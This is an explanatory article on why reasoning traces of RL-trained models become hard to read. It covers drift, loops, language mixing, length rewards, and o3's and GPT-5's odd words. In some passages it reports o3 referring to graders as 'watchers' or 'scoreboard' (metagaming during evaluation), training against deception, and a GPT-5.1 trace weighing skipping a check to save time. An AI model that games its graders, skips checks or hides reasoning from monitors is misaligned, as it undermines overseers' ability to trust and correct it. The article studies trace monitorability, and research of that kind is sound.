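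The result supports the hypothesis but doesn't settle it. It covers only three models and one dataset, and Llama and Gemma still got only 23% and 12% right after RL, so poor reasoning may account for some of the difficulty. The SFT models were also trained on clear, human-written solutions, so comparing the RL models with them can't show whether RL made the traces less legible than they were before training.

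The researchers also had models from separate RL runs read each other's traces. Llama and Gemma models were worse at this after RL than after SFT, which suggests that each run developed its own quirks. Drift and accidental by-products would both produce that pattern. If RL were pushing the models toward a single best language for the task, the runs should have become more alike.

The KL penalty is another restraint. GRPO estimates the divergence for an output as

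D_KL = π_ref/π_θ − log(π_ref/π_θ) − 1

which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek set its weight β to 0.001. In this formula, an output that has become more likely than it was under the reference model feels a pull back of at most 0.001, while a correct attempt with an advantage of +1 starts with a push of 1. The pull could still slow down random drift, because random pushes tend to cancel and the pull always acts in the same direction. It is far too weak to stop text that regularly accompanies success.

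DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, or about 25 times during R1-Zero's training. The researchers wanted to leave the model room to explore, since thousands of steps can take it far from where it began. The penalty therefore limited the speed of changes in the language more than their total size. The clip was also loose, at least for R1. In that model's first RL stage, ε was 10, so the clip had no effect on a successful output until its probability reached 11 times its earlier value.

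Sampling temperature controls how often unlikely tokens appear. The software divides the model's scores for the possible next tokens by the temperature T before converting them to probabilities. T = 1, the setting used to train R1-Zero, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A token that is 1,000 times less likely than the most likely token at T = 1 becomes 100 times less likely at T = 1.5 and about 19,000 times less likely at T = 0.7. DeepSeek lowered the temperature to 0.7 for R1's second RL stage because higher settings produced incoherent text.

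### Experiments with temperature and the KL penalty

In autumn 2025, participants in a mentored research programme tried to produce unreadable traces. They applied GRPO to two small Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that had already learned to imitate R1's traces. Most runs used 128 questions per step and five attempts per question, and another model, Grok 4 Fast, rated the readability of the traces from 0 to 100. These ratings are hard to compare with Sullivan and Koller's guessing test. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that researchers do not define legibility consistently.

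High temperature was the most effective way to produce odd text. The researchers trained at a temperature of 1.5 and added a small entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability over more tokens. In several runs on GSM8K, strange tokens became increasingly common while accuracy held steady or improved. Without the bonus, or at a temperature of 1.3, there was little or no odd text. On a larger and more varied set of about 64,000 problems, training at 1.5 produced odd text even without the bonus, and the model still wrote some nonsense when sampled at a normal temperature.

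The useful reasoning stayed readable throughout. Words such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" appeared between sensible steps, and the models seemed to have learned to continue reasoning after them. The same odd words appeared in runs with different random seeds, whereas Sullivan and Koller found habits that diverged between runs. The original model may already have had a slight tendency to write these words, though the team didn't test this.

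The team also made the KL coefficient negative, so that the model was rewarded for moving away from the reference. The model often solved the problem in clear language and then added hundreds of repeated punctuation marks or other junk, which increased the divergence without disturbing the finished solution. At a temperature of 0.3, models with a negative coefficient often remained fully readable even after two passes through the data. The incentive to diverge apparently had little effect unless the model also produced enough odd text for the updates to reinforce.

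These experiments show that odd text can spread during RL without helping the model, but not that this happens in large models, which train for much longer on harder tasks. A temperature of 1.5 is also unusual, and it damages the final answer as well as the trace.

### Rewards for shorter traces

Developers often want shorter traces because every token costs money. A reward for brevity gives the model a reason to drop words, so it might be expected to produce a dense private shorthand. The same participants tested this on the 7-billion-parameter model with the reward

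r = 1[correct] − α |n_target − n|

where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, n is the length of the response in tokens, and n_target is the length that the prompt asks for. With α = 0.002, a response that misses the target by 100 tokens loses 0.2, and one that misses it by 500 loses as much as a correct answer is worth.

The first runs used a mix of 10-token and 500-token targets. After 8,000 examples, the model used about 270 tokens when the target was 10 and got 86.5% of those problems right, compared with 88.8% when the target was 500. It had become briefer with little loss of accuracy. With the longer target, it sometimes made up a second problem to fill the space.

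Stricter training made the model worse at mathematics. In a run of about 30,000 examples with a target of 50 tokens, the model learned to write exactly 50 tokens and mostly stopped doing useful calculations. The researchers then allowed a margin of 50 tokens without penalty and lowered the target gradually. Responses fell to about 180 tokens, but accuracy dropped from a peak of 80% to 47%. These shorter responses were generally legible, though not always coherent. None of these runs produced a compressed language that the model could use but people couldn't read.

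A larger model with more training might still find one. But at this scale, the model met a tight budget by leaving out work, and the text it still wrote was in ordinary language.

Pressure to write more may be a greater risk to readability. Another researcher has informally described training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to forecast events. The task was too hard for the model to reason about productively, and its traces kept getting shorter, so he penalized any trace outside a set range of lengths. The text was normal with a range of 600 ± 400 tokens, began to stop making sense at 1,000 ± 200, and was complete gibberish with a target of about 1,600, the traces' original length. This is weak evidence, because he has lost the training logs and published only one example, but it suggests that a model with nothing useful left to write may fill the remaining space with nonsense if doing so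 doesn't make the answer worse.

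## Traces that mix languages

Mixed-language traces are among the easier odd traces to interpret, because anyone who knows both languages can usually follow them. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba. While solving an English word problem about an invented currency, the model calculated in English that 56 Drinkets are worth 6 Trinkets, confirmed the result in a short line of Chinese, and finished in English.

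*DeepSeek-R1* attributes the mixing in R1-Zero's traces to its base model, which was trained on text in several languages, especially English and Chinese. A model pretrained this way can express the same idea in more than one language, and an outcome reward doesn't favor the prompt's language. During R1's later RL, DeepSeek noticed that mixing was especially common when the prompts were in several languages.

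### Mixing at different stages of training

Li and colleagues compared models from successive stages of training on MATH-500, using English and Chinese versions of each problem. They ignored formulas and standard mathematical names when counting switches. These are their results for the Chinese prompts:

| Model | Most recent kind of training | Problems with a switch | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
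| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT and preference rewards | 8.8% | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Outcome rewards | 77.4% | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B (later release) | Outcome rewards | 29.2% | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SFT and preference rewards | 8.4% | 0.08% |
| R1-Zero | Outcome rewards | 10.9% | 0.82% |
| R1 | Outcome rewards and a language reward | 27.1% | 0.38% |

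With English prompts, none of these models switched languages on more than 0.6% of problems. English words therefore appeared in Chinese traces far more often than Chinese words did in English traces.

SFT and preference rewards seem to reduce mixing, probably because people write and prefer responses in one language. Outcome-based RL seems to increase it, although Li and colleagues call this conclusion preliminary because the models also differ in other ways. R1-Zero switched languages on fewer problems than R1, although DeepSeek's account suggests the opposite. Li and colleagues think this may be because they always took the model's most likely next token. However, R1-Zero wrote a smaller share of its text in Chinese, so which model mixes more depends on the measure.

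They also followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to imitate R1 through RL training. At the start, 25% of its responses to English problems mixed languages, and by step 1,800 all of them did. Up to step 800, mixed responses scored higher on average than single-language ones, so GRPO would have reinforced them, including every Chinese word in them.

This doesn't show that the Chinese words helped, since they may only have accompanied good reasoning. At step 1,200, single-language responses scored slightly higher, 0.611 against 0.555, yet mixing later reached 100%. The sample may also have been very small, since all the reported percentages are multiples of 1/64.

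Li and colleagues found four kinds of language switch in QwQ-32B-Preview's traces. Most often, the model switched for a short phrase that is clearer or more compact in the other language. In one Chinese trace, it used the English word "undefined" to describe a division. The English word is one token, while each Chinese equivalent takes two tokens and is more ambiguous. The model also used English for technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity", and for stock phrases such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer". Sometimes it changed language completely after getting stuck, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

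### Which prompts lead to mixing

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) looked at a wider range of languages. It tested 12 models: R1, six smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 (distilled models), QwQ-32B, three Qwen3 models and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

One set of tasks was knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model has to work out which characters lie. The puzzles had two to eight characters and came in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi and Japanese. The other set was multiple-choice questions on 18 subjects, in 15 languages.

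The researchers used a program to identify the language of each line of a trace, then calculated the entropy of the language shares. The entropy is zero if all the lines are in one language and rises as the text is spread more evenly over several. This measure can miss a single foreign word inside a line. It would also be zero for traces written entirely in English, even if the questions were in Hindi.

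Traces for English and Chinese prompts mostly stayed in the prompt's language. For prompts in other languages, the models often mixed in English, Chinese or both. The 70-billion-parameter distilled model mixed Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese on Arabic puzzles. R1 itself was less consistent, and its entropy was 0.48 for French and 0.22 for Hindi but only 0.06 for Arabic and 0.01 for Japanese.

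Mixing also increased with difficulty. For the 70-billion-parameter model, entropy rose from 0.11 on elementary mathematics to 0.32 at high-school level and 0.39 at college level. It was higher in science and mathematics than in other subjects, even though the models were no less accurate in science and mathematics. The language detector may account for part of this, since lines full of symbols are hard to classify.

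The final answers mostly stayed in the prompt's language. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training, which usually rewards a good answer without constraining the trace. That is plausible, but they did not track the behaviour back through training. Pretraining could also teach a model to answer in the language of the question, since people usually do.

Training on example traces can also increase mixing. Wang and colleagues compared three distilled models with the models DeepSeek had started from and found that average entropy on the puzzles was higher after distillation in every case. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.07 to 0.23. They suspect the examples were mostly in English and Chinese, but DeepSeek has not published the language breakdown.

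### Languages inside the model

A model's internal processing may favour a different language from the one it is writing in. Wang and colleagues looked for this using the logit lens. Normally, a model converts only the output of its last layer into a prediction of the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the outputs of earlier layers, which gives a rough picture of the token each layer would predict.

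When the 70-billion-parameter model worked on Hindi puzzles, most of its layers favoured tokens in the Latin alphabet. Devanagari, the Hindi script, appeared only in the final layers. As the puzzles got harder, the Latin share rose and the Devanagari share fell, both inside the model and in its traces. Across three distilled models prompted in Arabic and Hindi, the correlations between internal and written script use ranged from 0.72 to almost 1.

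These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because each compares only seven levels of difficulty, and any two quantities that change steadily with difficulty will correlate strongly. The results fit the idea that models switch to the language they process most easily, but they don't show that the internal preference causes the switch.

### Whether mixing helps

To test the effect of the reasoning language, Wang and colleagues blocked all tokens outside chosen scripts until the trace ended, then let the model write its answer freely. The table gives the average accuracy of three distilled models on the puzzles. Han script means Chinese characters, which Japanese also uses alongside its own scripts.

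| Prompt language | No restriction | Prompt's own script | Latin only | Han only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% |
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% |
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% |

Restricting the trace to Latin script improved accuracy a lot on Arabic, Hindi and Japanese prompts. Restricting it to Han script helped less consistently and made two of the three models worse on Japanese puzzles. For English, French and Chinese prompts, accuracy stayed about the same when the trace was restricted to the prompt's own script and fell when it was restricted to the other script.

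These results support reasoning in a language the model handles well more than they support mixing languages, though Wang and colleagues take them as a reason to doubt that developers should eliminate mixing. For Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, the unrestricted traces, which could combine languages, did worse than those limited to Latin script. Allowing both Latin and Han characters was no better on average than allowing Latin alone. One result does favour mixing. On Arabic puzzles, the 32-billion-parameter model reached 81% with Arabic and Han characters allowed, compared with 37% for Arabic alone and 45% for Han alone.

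Li and colleagues ran a similar test on QwQ-32B-Preview. When they blocked English in its responses to Chinese prompts, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 5.6 percentage points. They acknowledge that blocking tokens can itself disrupt a model, so some of the loss may have nothing to do with language. But the same restriction improved accuracy on fill-in questions from China's college entrance exam. The model did better on the Chinese versions of these questions than on the English versions, but it still tended to switch to English.

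The researchers also forced or prevented language switches at individual points and compared the results with and without the switch. Across the 2,144 cases in their MATH-500 test set, switching made no difference to whether the answer was correct in 1,699, helped in 241 and did harm in 204. They then trained a small network to predict from the model's internal activity which switches would help. Using its predictions to block or force switches raised accuracy by 1.62 points on MATH-500 and 2.92 on the exam questions, though the gains varied considerably between test splits.

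The evidence from Li and colleagues suggests that some language switches help, but that models don't always switch at useful points. It gives weaker support to their conclusion that mixing is a deliberate strategy.

*Logic-RL* (2025) reports Chinese words in the traces of a mainly English model trained on knights-and-knaves puzzles, and suggests that mixing might be a fallback. According to Wang and colleagues, the study also found that responses without mixing were more accurate. Difficulty could explain this, because harder puzzles lead to both more mixing and more mistakes.

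Longer training can reduce the accuracy a model loses by reasoning in the prompt's language instead of English. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters on prompts in 11 languages. They rewarded some runs for reasoning in English and others for reasoning in the prompt's language. On the languages seen in training, the runs rewarded for English were more accurate by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Earlier studies with little or no training in languages other than English had found gaps of 10 points or more.

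English helped much more with Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than with French, Chinese, Japanese or German. It raised one small Gemma model's scores on easy mathematics by more than 10 points in several languages. In a few other runs, the reward for English didn't change the language of the traces, and most of its advantage disappeared. This suggests that the model benefited from actually reasoning in English.

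These experiments compare one reasoning language with another, so they don't test mixing within a trace. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) reports that sampling traces in several languages during RL raised average accuracy by 6.6% on a multilingual set of mathematics problems when added to GSPO, a variant of GRPO. This doesn't test mixing within a trace either, but variety between attempts may help a model find good solutions even if each trace keeps to one language.

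### Rewarding one language

To reduce mixing in R1, DeepSeek added a language consistency reward:

R_language = (number of target-language words in the trace) / (number of words in the trace)

A trace of 1,000 words with 300 in other languages scores 0.7. DeepSeek added this score directly to the rest of the reward, for both reasoning and other tasks.

DeepSeek tested the reward's effect on a 7-billion-parameter distilled model. Language consistency gradually declined during RL without the reward but stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower. Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both cite this result as a loss of performance in R1, but the experiment used the much smaller model. DeepSeek kept the reward because it makes the traces easier for people to read.

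Suppose R1 makes four correct attempts at a question, with language scores of 1.0, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.7. If we leave out the format reward, which is the same for all four, their total rewards are 2.0, 2.0, 1.7 and 1.7. The mean is 1.85 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so GRPO gives them advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Without the language reward, all four would have the same total, so the model would learn nothing from the question.

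GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages would be the same if the lower scores were 0.99 instead of 0.7. When all the attempts are equally accurate, a small reward for style can therefore have as much effect as the reward for accuracy. Suppose four attempts are correct, but one contains a single foreign word in a thousand. If it scores 0.999 for language and the others score 1, its advantage is about −1.73, the same as for the only wrong answer in a group of four.

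It has less influence when some attempts are wrong. Take one attempt of each kind:

| Attempt | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, one language | 2.0 | +1.25 |
| Correct, mixed | 1.7 | +0.67 |
| Wrong, one language | 1.0 | −0.67 |
| Wrong, mixed | 0.7 | −1.25 |

The update still makes the correct mixed attempt more likely, but favours it only about half as strongly as the other correct one. If all four attempts are wrong, their rewards again differ only in the language reward, so the update reinforces wrong attempts that stay in one language. This is one way the language reward could reduce accuracy.

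Dobler and colleagues avoided this by giving the language reward only to correct attempts. For the languages used in training, their rewards brought over 90% of traces into the chosen language. They rewarded traces in the prompt's language only where at least 2.5% of a model's traces already used it, because RL needs some examples to reinforce.

*LANG* (2026) uses a stricter rule, giving a reward of 1 only if the answer is correct, the format is right, and both the trace and the answer are in the question's language. A correct attempt that mixes languages gets zero, the same as a wrong one. If every correct attempt in a group mixes languages, the model learns nothing from them.

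*Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* reports that a language reward and a small amount of multilingual data made the Magistral model much more consistent in its language, with minimal loss of performance. But such a reward doesn't guarantee a trace in one language, since Wang and colleagues still found mixing in R1, which was also trained with a language reward.

### Non-Latin text in GPT-5.3-Codex

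Mixing has also appeared in a more recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Its system card (2026) includes measurements by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage. Apollo found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2.

Apollo says the foreign words in otherwise English reasoning often made sense as substitutes for English words. This resembles the phrase-level switching that Li and colleagues found. But the foreign words appeared more often when the reasoning had deteriorated into repetitive loops, so some may not have been useful.

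The increase is large, but the figures don't show whether a change in rewards, training data or something else caused it. Apollo's tests also differ from ordinary use, and a count of non-Latin scripts misses foreign words written in the Latin alphabet, such as French or Spanish words.

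## Unusual words in the traces of OpenAI's o3

The reasoning traces of OpenAI's o3 contain English words such as "overshadow", "illusions", "disclaim", "vantage" and "marinade" in places where their usual meanings often don't fit. A dictionary therefore helps less with these words than with a Chinese word in an English trace.

OpenAI doesn't publish o3's raw traces, so the evidence comes mainly from researchers with special access. In September 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI released a paper on training o3 and o4-mini not to deceive, with excerpts from the traces and an appendix on the vocabulary used in them. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked the use of several words during part of o3's training.

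The words can seem more sinister than they are because most of the excerpts come from safety tests. The model already used them before the training against deception described in the 2025 paper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about the paper, that some readers thought this training had produced the words.

### Shifted meanings and loops

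Some of the odd words still have a function in the sentence. In one excerpt, o3 writes that a developer's instruction outranks a user's and therefore "overshadows" it, where most people would write "overrides". In another, "disclaim" introduces something that the developers have announced, so it seems to mean "state". The model also uses "overshadow" as a noun, as in "They may test overshadow". A reader can guess the meaning in the first two cases, but probably not in the third.

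Other passages are hard to read as sentences. 1a3orn quotes a trace that starts with a sensible remark about tests, continues with "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", and then repeats words like these more than ten times. In another trace, o3 ended a similar loop by writing "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", then continued in fairly normal English.

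Only the shifted meanings are semantic drift, a gradual change during training in what a model uses a word to mean. A model can loop without any word changing its meaning. Loops and drift are easy to confuse in o3 because its loops repeat words that it uses oddly elsewhere, but the two may have different causes.

A single trace can contain both understandable reasoning and phrases with no clear meaning. A forum user posted an excerpt, which they attribute to o3, from its work on a chemistry question. The excerpt begins with reasoning a chemist could follow, placing a double bond between two carbon atoms in a ring. Lines that would tell a chemist nothing then interrupt the chemistry, such as "Let's vantage illusions parted" and "Simpler: Use bridging illusions".

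Hobbhahn also describes clipped sentences such as "Now we send email, let's craft", which leave out most of the connecting words. He suspects the cause is a lot of RL with a length penalty, but says his team doesn't know. A length penalty could explain the missing words, but it can't easily explain loops, because each repetition makes the trace longer. o3's traces also weren't short overall, and the longest one his team read was about the length of *Macbeth*.

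Asking o3 what the words mean has not helped much. In one user's chat, it defined "marinade" as its shorthand for a requirement it had to keep, but in other chats it gave different explanations, including "let this soak in". These explanations were probably guesses. Schoen points out in forum comments that such answers don't show whether o3 can use the words while reasoning. A model may have a habit that it can't explain in a separate conversation.

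### Comparing traces with web text

To find the unusual words systematically, Schoen and colleagues compared how often words occur in the traces with how often they occur in web text, using frequency data from 2017. The comparison amounts to a ratio for each word w:

over-representation of w = (share of trace words that are w) / (share of web words that are w)

The researchers then looked for extreme outliers. According to a forum summary of the paper's charts, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in the traces as in web text. At that ratio, a word that makes up one in ten million words on the web would make up six in every thousand words of the traces.

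Some over-representation is normal. Any collection of working notes will contain "suppose" and "check" more often than the web does, and notes on safety tests will contain more words about rules and testing. But the paper also has results on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and Schoen says the odd words were more common there than in the safety tests. Questions about chemistry or physics give the model no particular reason to write "overshadow", so the subject of the safety tests can't be the main explanation.

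A high ratio is hard to interpret because it can come from a word spread through many sentences or from one long loop. A forum user who searched the published traces found "marinade" 114 times, 100 of them in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade", so the count for that word mostly reflects looping. The examples of "overshadow" and "disclaim" in working sentences suggest that drift accounts for some of their use, but the ratios don't show how much.

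### Words for the grader

Comparing word frequencies with those on the web works less well for finding words that have changed what they refer to but aren't extreme outliers. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found three such words in o3's traces, "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", but only after a lot of reading by hand.

The researchers studied a period of what OpenAI calls capabilities-focused RL, which trains a model to do tasks well. This period came before any safety training. They ran several checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) on the same five tests and looked at what each word referred to. In a game, for instance, "scoreboard" would normally mean the game's own scoreboard, but it could also mean something outside the situation in the prompt, such as a program that might be grading the model's output.

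o3 rarely used the three words early in this stretch of training but used them more often as it went on, and a growing share of the uses referred to something outside the situation in the prompt. Its use of "reward" changed the same way. The tests were the same at every checkpoint, so differences between prompts can't explain the trend.

It may still overstate how much the meanings changed. Over the same period, o3 began to write more about grading in general, which alone could make "watchers" more common and shift what it usually refers to, even if the word's meaning stayed the same. A cleaner test would take only the passages about graders and count which nouns o3 used for them at each checkpoint.

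People also disagree about how far these words have moved from English. 1a3orn quotes a trace in which "watchers" seems to mean people who may be reading the trace, and calls this use slightly idiosyncratic. One reader replied that the basic meaning made perfect sense. In later forum comments, 1a3orn argues that such new jargon is far from a new language. Schoen agrees that nobody is claiming o3 invented one, but says the published examples go well beyond ordinary words with slightly more formal meanings.

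"Aggregator" supports Schoen better than "watchers" does, because it usually means something that collects material from several places, which is further from grading. However, all three words were measured on only five tests. The researchers chose them for technical reasons and say there is no principled reason to combine these five in particular.

"Redwood" has probably drifted furthest from its ordinary meaning. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, but o3 used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI" in the five tests, and up to 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens in one of them. The meaning varied but usually related to deception, evaluation or alignment. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, noticed that GPT-5 also sometimes attributed its tests to Redwood Research when someone else had written them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that the model may not be wrong about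 who wrote the test, because it seems to use the name for almost anything to do with AI safety.

Another common word in the traces is "Myself", capitalized even in the middle of a sentence. Schoen believes that o3 often uses it for the part of the model that writes the trace, as distinct from ChatGPT, which writes the answer. Another forum user found it interchangeable with "I" and "we". One published excerpt supports both readings, since it contains "Myself (analysis channel)" and, a little later, "Myself as ChatGPT". The distinction seems real in some places, but o3 doesn't apply it consistently.

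### When the loops appeared

The order in which these habits developed matters because different stages of training used different signals. The table puts together what researchers have reported.

| Stage of o3's training | Vocabulary | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the capabilities RL | "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" are rare | Not reported |
| Late in the capabilities RL, before safety training | All three are more common and refer more often to something outside the prompt; "vantage", "illusions" and "Myself" also appear | Much rarer than in the released model, according to Schoen's forum comments |
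| Released model, after safety training | "Disclaim", "vantage" and "overshadow" are familiar features | Long loops appear in published traces |

The evidence for early drift is fairly good. Besides the trend in the three words for graders, Schoen and Nitishinskaya published excerpts from a late checkpoint that had not been through safety training. In one, o3 writes that someone can "inspect vantage of conversation", and in another it adds "(makes illusions)" in the middle of a sentence about its reward. In the forum discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, one author quotes a longer passage that contains "But bigger vantage" and "But overshadow parted illusions". Each phrase is followed by an argument in clipped but mostly understandable English rather than by a loop.

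The evidence for when the loops appeared is weaker, because neither the post nor its footnotes date them. The claim that they came later rests on comments Schoen made in several online discussions after OpenAI allowed the release of a few more traces from before safety training. He says loops such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far less common in those traces, and that the worst examples in the released model seem to be a direct result of safety training.

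Schoen has read far more of these traces than most outsiders, and he says the finding surprised him. He had understood from OpenAI's papers and statements that its safety training didn't affect legibility much, though he adds that the company may never have said so outright. He doesn't give loop rates for the two stages, and readers can't work them out from the published excerpts, because there are few excerpts and many have cuts that could have removed a loop.

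Traces from before safety training were also hard to read. Schoen compares them to his own phone notes, written in a shorthand that has changed over time and that other people probably couldn't follow. Another forum user, who disagrees with him about much else, accepts that these traces lack the extreme loops but still finds them harder to follow than any other model's. If both are right, capabilities RL had already made o3's traces hard to read, and safety training then added most of the loops.

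### How safety training could have caused loops

Schoen says that OpenAI's safety training included supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces. If this fine-tuning caused the loops, then supervising the traces directly made them less readable.

Hobbhahn's talk gives an idea of what such training can involve, though it describes the later experiment against deception, not o3's original safety training. The researchers put a set of rules in the prompt and had the model write traces and actions. They kept the examples in which the model behaved well and reasoned about the rules, then fine-tuned it on them with the rules removed from the prompt. In a final round of RL, they rewarded only the model's actions, not its reasoning.

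A filter like this selects for what the reasoning is about, so a trace could pass even with "overshadow" or "vantage" in every other line. SFT would then teach the model to copy those words along with the good reasoning. By contrast, DeepSeek's filter for R1's example traces selected directly for readability.

Copying doesn't fully explain the increase, however. If the examples came from a version of o3 that rarely looped, they would have contained few loops. Even a few loops could have been enough, because each repetition in an example also trains the model to repeat the word again. Alternatively, habits from safety training may have clashed with habits from capabilities RL, one of the explanations 1a3orn lists for odd text.

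SFT may not have been responsible. If o3's safety training ended with a round of RL that scored only the model's answers and actions, that round could have reinforced loops that happened to accompany successful attempts, which would be spillover from answer supervision. Comparing o3 before and after all of its safety training can't separate the effects of SFT and RL. Researchers would need to count loops in a checkpoint from between the two stages.

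Trace supervision may have made o3's traces harder to read, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. The case still shows why we shouldn't assume that training on traces will make them clearer. The result depends on what developers select for, and selecting for safety is different from selecting for clear writing.

### The same words in GPT-5 and later models

GPT-5 kept much of o3's vocabulary. In excerpts that METR published from its tests, GPT-5 writes "Now overshadow" and "Ear illusions" between sensible notes about saving and training a model. Its traces also have features that readers had not seen in o3's. In some places, a stray pair of quotation marks appears where a word should be. The traces also contain long rows of dots, and a commenter on 1a3orn's post noticed that nearly every block had exactly 16 of them.

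The reason the words carried over is unknown. Forum users have suggested that GPT-5 shares a base model with o3, or that OpenAI trained it partly on o3's traces. OLMo-3 seems to have picked up "wait" through this kind of training. Some users object that OpenAI could have filtered out the strange text before training. Others reply that this would have been difficult if nearly all of o3's traces contained some of it.

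Schoen says his team didn't find the unusual words in gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's open-weights models. He guesses that OpenAI filtered them out at some point, but stresses that he doesn't know. Their absence is unfortunate for outside researchers, who could have studied the words freely in an open-weights model.

Some forum users say that traces became more ordinary with GPT-5.1. The best public evidence is in *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (METR, 2025), but it covers only 81 transcripts from two checkpoints. METR reports limited evidence that the model's traces contain less non-standard language than GPT-5's. It still found several instances, and thought the traces were similar in character overall.

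One of its examples is a trace from a programming task, about whether to reuse solutions the model already has. The trace includes a calculation that 76 of 117 problems, or 65%, come with a solution in the right programming language, and it raises the option of skipping a check to save time. The sentences are short and joined by semicolons, but a programmer could follow nearly all of them. The odd phrase is "code illusions", which appears as a reason a solution might be invalid. It perhaps means code that only looks correct.

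There is even less public evidence about GPT-5.2. A forum user points to two published traces that contain none of o3's strange words, though the reasoning otherwise reads much like o3's. Two traces are too few to show that GPT-5.2 doesn't use these words. Even without them, traces could still be hard to read, since GPT-5.3-Codex, a later model, used far more non-Latin text than GPT-5.

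## How common unreadable traces are, and whether the odd text helps

Someone chose which excerpts from o3 and GPT-5 to publish, so the strange passages in them can't show how often models write this way. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, scored the traces of 14 models to find out. His most striking result was that R1 often writes gibberish, but it later turned out that he had probably used a faulty copy of R1.

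### Scores for 14 models

Ten of the 14 were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, a large Qwen3 model and six versions of Claude. Jose classed the other four (DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1) as non-reasoning models. All 14 answered questions from GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science test, without the usual answer choices, which made the questions harder.

GPT-4o then rated how hard the traces were to read, on a scale starting at 1 for fully readable text. Jose illustrates the scale with excerpts from R1's work on a chemistry question. At 3, the sentences are somewhat condensed. At 5, a stray word replaces part of a chemical name, as in "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2". At 7, unrelated words break up almost every phrase. At 8, little of the chemistry is left, though the excerpt still ends with a boxed answer. Jose considers text above 5 hard to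 monitor.

R1-Zero had a mean score of 4.59, R1 4.30 and QwQ 3.78, while the distilled models averaged about 3.3. All the reasoning models except Claude sometimes wrote unreadable passages, but their final answers were always readable. Jose also scored the traces in chunks of about 5,000 characters and found that the beginnings were usually clear and most of the unreadable text came later.

He concluded that RL was the likely cause, mainly because DeepSeek-V3, which both R1 and R1-Zero are built on, almost never wrote unreadable text. He doubted that the models were losing track in long contexts, because the answer is readable even though it comes last, when the context is longest. He suggested instead that a model's training on readable prose affects the start of a trace most, and has less effect as the text becomes less familiar to the model.

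The Claude result suggests that a model can perform well with readable traces. But Jose cautions that Claude models gained less from reasoning than the others did, so Anthropic may have given them less outcome-based RL. Some of the Claude scores may also be based on Anthropic's summaries instead of the raw traces.

### The faulty copy of R1

R1's weights are public, so many companies run copies of the model and sell access to them. Jose used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to these companies. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist had often used R1 the same way and found its traces long but fluent, even on hard questions. Jose's examples looked more like what nostalgebraist calls "token soup", which reads almost as if someone had picked words at random from the model's vocabulary. R1 can produce such text when a server is badly configured.

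In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist (2026) reran Jose's code on R1, changing only the company running the model, from Targon to Novita. The experiment used 100 questions, with three traces for each.

| | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 4.305 | 2.280 |
| Standard deviation | 2.135 | 0.755 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
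| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace in the rerun scored above 5. Jose's paper reports that 29.4% of traces were highly unreadable, a figure nostalgebraist couldn't reproduce from the published data. The gap between the original results and the rerun is large on either figure.

In principle, Novita's copy could have been the faulty one. Jose remembered that the companies returning readable traces were the ones marked as running a compressed version of R1, which can be less accurate. But as far as nostalgebraist could tell, Targon and Novita both used the same compressed format, with eight bits for each weight. The accuracy figures are better evidence, because a damaged copy should do worse on the task, and Targon's did worse than Novita's.

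The difference was greatest where Targon's traces had been least readable. On questions whose three original traces averaged 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because it only includes questions on which Targon's run had gone badly. The overall figures in the table don't have this selection bias.

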